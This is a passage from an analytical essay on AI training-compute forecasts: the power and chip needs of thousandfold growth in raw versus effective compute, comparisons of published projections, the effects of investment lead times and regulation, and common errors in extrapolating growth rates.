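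The next largest source of error is the starting point, because developers publish little about training compute. Epoch AI marks its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative, and its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans a factor of nine. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. Growth of 4x a year from Grok 4 would have given 2 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026, so if that guess is right, the record is only about four months behind the trend.

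The best models may be much smaller than the largest. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Another forum user replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so a few may have used more. A thousandfold step from 10²⁶ FLOP ends at 10²⁹ and needs a fifth of the chips in the projection above, so estimates of what "a thousand times today's models" would require can differ fivefold even if they assume the same growth rate.

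### Three steps in effective compute

The picture changes completely if effective compute is what grows a thousandfold. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold every year. Over five years that is a gain of 3⁵, or 243x, and raw compute has to supply only the rest:

1,000 / 243 ≈ 4.1

The first step would then take about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which 300,000 H100-equivalents could perform in 100 days. Colossus 2 already has five times that many H100-equivalents. Raw compute would have to grow only 1.33x a year, and chips become more efficient at about the same rate, so even the third step would need roughly 0.1 GW of power.

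That result relies on algorithms improving at the same pace for fifteen years, which would make them 14 million times as efficient. A single H100 could then repeat all of Grok 4's training in about twelve hours. I wouldn't rule it out, but no measurement of past progress comes close to supporting such a long extrapolation.

Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly if raw compute grew only 1.33x a year. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that developers with less compute run fewer or smaller experiments, so they find new methods less often. Another is that some methods help more as training runs get larger, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

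A simple model shows how much this matters. Let r be the yearly growth in raw compute. Part of algorithmic progress grows as r^0.35, the exponent implied by the results of Gundlach and colleagues, and part is a constant, k:

growth in effective compute = r × r^0.35 × k

If algorithms improve 3x a year when r is 4, k is about 1.85. For effective compute to grow a thousandfold in five years, r then has to be about 1.77, which means raw compute grows 17x over the five years. A harsher version assumes that all progress would stop if compute stopped growing. In that case, r has to be 2.16, and raw compute grows 47x in five years.

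| Algorithmic progress | Raw compute per step | Power, mid-2030 | Power, mid-2035 | Power, mid-2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3x a year | 4.1x | 0.07 to 0.09 GW | 0.05 to 0.11 GW | 0.04 to 0.14 GW |
| Depends partly on compute | 17x | 0.3 to 0.4 GW | 0.9 to 2 GW | 3 to 10 GW |
| Depends wholly on compute | 47x | 0.8 to 1.1 GW | 7 to 15 GW | 60 to 200 GW |
| Stops | 1,000x | 16 to 23 GW | 3,000 to 6,700 GW | 550,000 to 1.9 million GW |

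The exponent of 0.35 comes from comparing Transformers with an older design and may not apply to improvements on today's models, so the middle rows are illustrations rather than forecasts. They still show that a second thousandfold step in effective compute could fit within the power that builders may have by 2035, while a second step in raw compute could not. A third step in effective compute is doubtful if progress depends wholly on compute, because it would need 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, slightly beyond the latency wall.

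### How published projections compare

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest training run will use 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, on hardware that costs $200 billion and needs about 10 GW of power. The report calls this a thousandfold increase because it counts from models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP. Measured from Grok 4, the increase is 200-fold, or 2.9x a year until mid-2030.

The inputs above give only 3 to 5 GW for a run of that size. Epoch AI got 10 GW by extending the past growth in training runs' power, 2.1x a year, instead of counting the chips a run would need. Its 2024 estimate did count chips, with a median of 100 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculated that this was enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly twice the first step.

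Both forecasts assume that investors will pay for each larger run in time. Epoch AI's article on lead times drops that assumption. It argues that investors will scale up perhaps tenfold, wait to see what the new models earn, and only then decide on the next increase. The wait gets longer as projects get larger:

| Investment in compute by one developer | What it has to wait for | Delay |
|---|---|---|
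| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On this view, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, and a developer's first trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030. Spending would grow about 1.5x a year from the $15 billion of compute that Epoch AI thought OpenAI had in 2025. With price-performance rising 1.37x a year, compute would grow only 2.1x a year, or 39-fold in five years.

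The first thousandfold step falls in the last row of that table. If its $470 to $660 billion cluster needed new chip factories, their construction would have had to start by mid-2026. That deadline may be too strict, since AI companies can outbid phone makers for existing capacity. Builders can also finish data centers much faster than usual. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of its size typically takes up to two years. But memory makers have no comparable capacity to divert from other customers, so some delay from building new factories seems likely.

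Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer take a larger share of that supply, growth of 4x a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI expects no sudden stop, because even flat spending would keep adding new and better chips for years.

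*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects growth close to the thousandfold rate for longer. It expects a 2028 model to use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 15 times its figure for 2026, or 3.9x a year. Sparser designs would double the gain in effective compute to 30x, but a shortage of training text might reduce that to about 20x. The calculation treats data as the limit and doesn't include money.

Forecasts in effective compute tend to sound bolder. If raw compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, a 2028 model would have about 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. Some analysts who use those rates expect the drivers of progress to last until 2028 and perhaps 2032, when further growth in spending and the number of researchers would become too expensive. That is compatible with the projection above, in which the first step in raw compute ends in 2030 and the second would begin around when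 they expect the drivers to fail.

Two other forecasts concern capability more than compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much more weight than Ord does to AI speeding up AI research. They disagree mostly about how far better software can make up for slower growth in compute. The rows of the effective-compute table differ in the same assumption.

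### Deliberate slowing

Companies or governments could also choose to stop this growth before hardware limits do. Epoch AI counts tight regulation among the most credible reasons for compute to fall below its trend. If developers stopped making training runs larger for six months and then resumed growth of 4x a year, every later run would be half the size it would have been on the same date, and each thousandfold step would arrive six months late.

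A lasting cap on raw compute would not cap effective compute, because algorithms could keep improving. backslashN worries that the cap may also be hard to enforce. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, about 14,500 H100-equivalents could train one in 100 days. That is 1% of Colossus 2, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters than those that now attract attention.

### Common errors

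The most serious mistake is mixing the three readings, usually by taking a forecast's growth rate from one quantity and its consequences from another. Someone might expect a thousandfold gain in effective compute by 2030 and conclude that it will take 20 GW, when it could take 0.1 GW. Or they might show that the world can power a training run a thousand times larger and conclude that AI will be a thousand times as capable. Writing a unit beside every number exposes the mistake: FLOP for raw compute, FLOP at a stated year's methods for effective compute, and a task length or index score for capability.

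**Counting a one-time gain as a trend** produces implausible results when the projection extends far enough. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027. If they instead kept lengthening 1.4x a year from 100 days in 2025, a run in 2040 would last 43 years. Lower precision and a developer's growing share of the world's chips are also one-time gains.

Measuring growth **from a peak** makes it look slower than it is, and measuring up to a peak makes it look faster. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even if it only tripled every quarter, it would grow about 80x a year and pass the output of the whole world in a little over two years, starting from $9 billion. The effect is milder for chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity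 is doubling every 7 months*, but that period includes the rush for H100s in 2023. New capacity has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate as the additions to it. Over five years the two rates give 391x and 98x. A projection should use a range for any rate that changes this much when the starting date moves by a year or two.

**Combining figures from different dates** is a less obvious mistake. Dividing Colossus 2's older power figure by its newer chip count gives 640 watts per H100-equivalent, which is a quarter too low, and the error carries through every later step of the projection. Comparing the ratio with its value a few months earlier will usually catch this, because a site's power per unit of computing seldom falls by a quarter without new kinds of chips.
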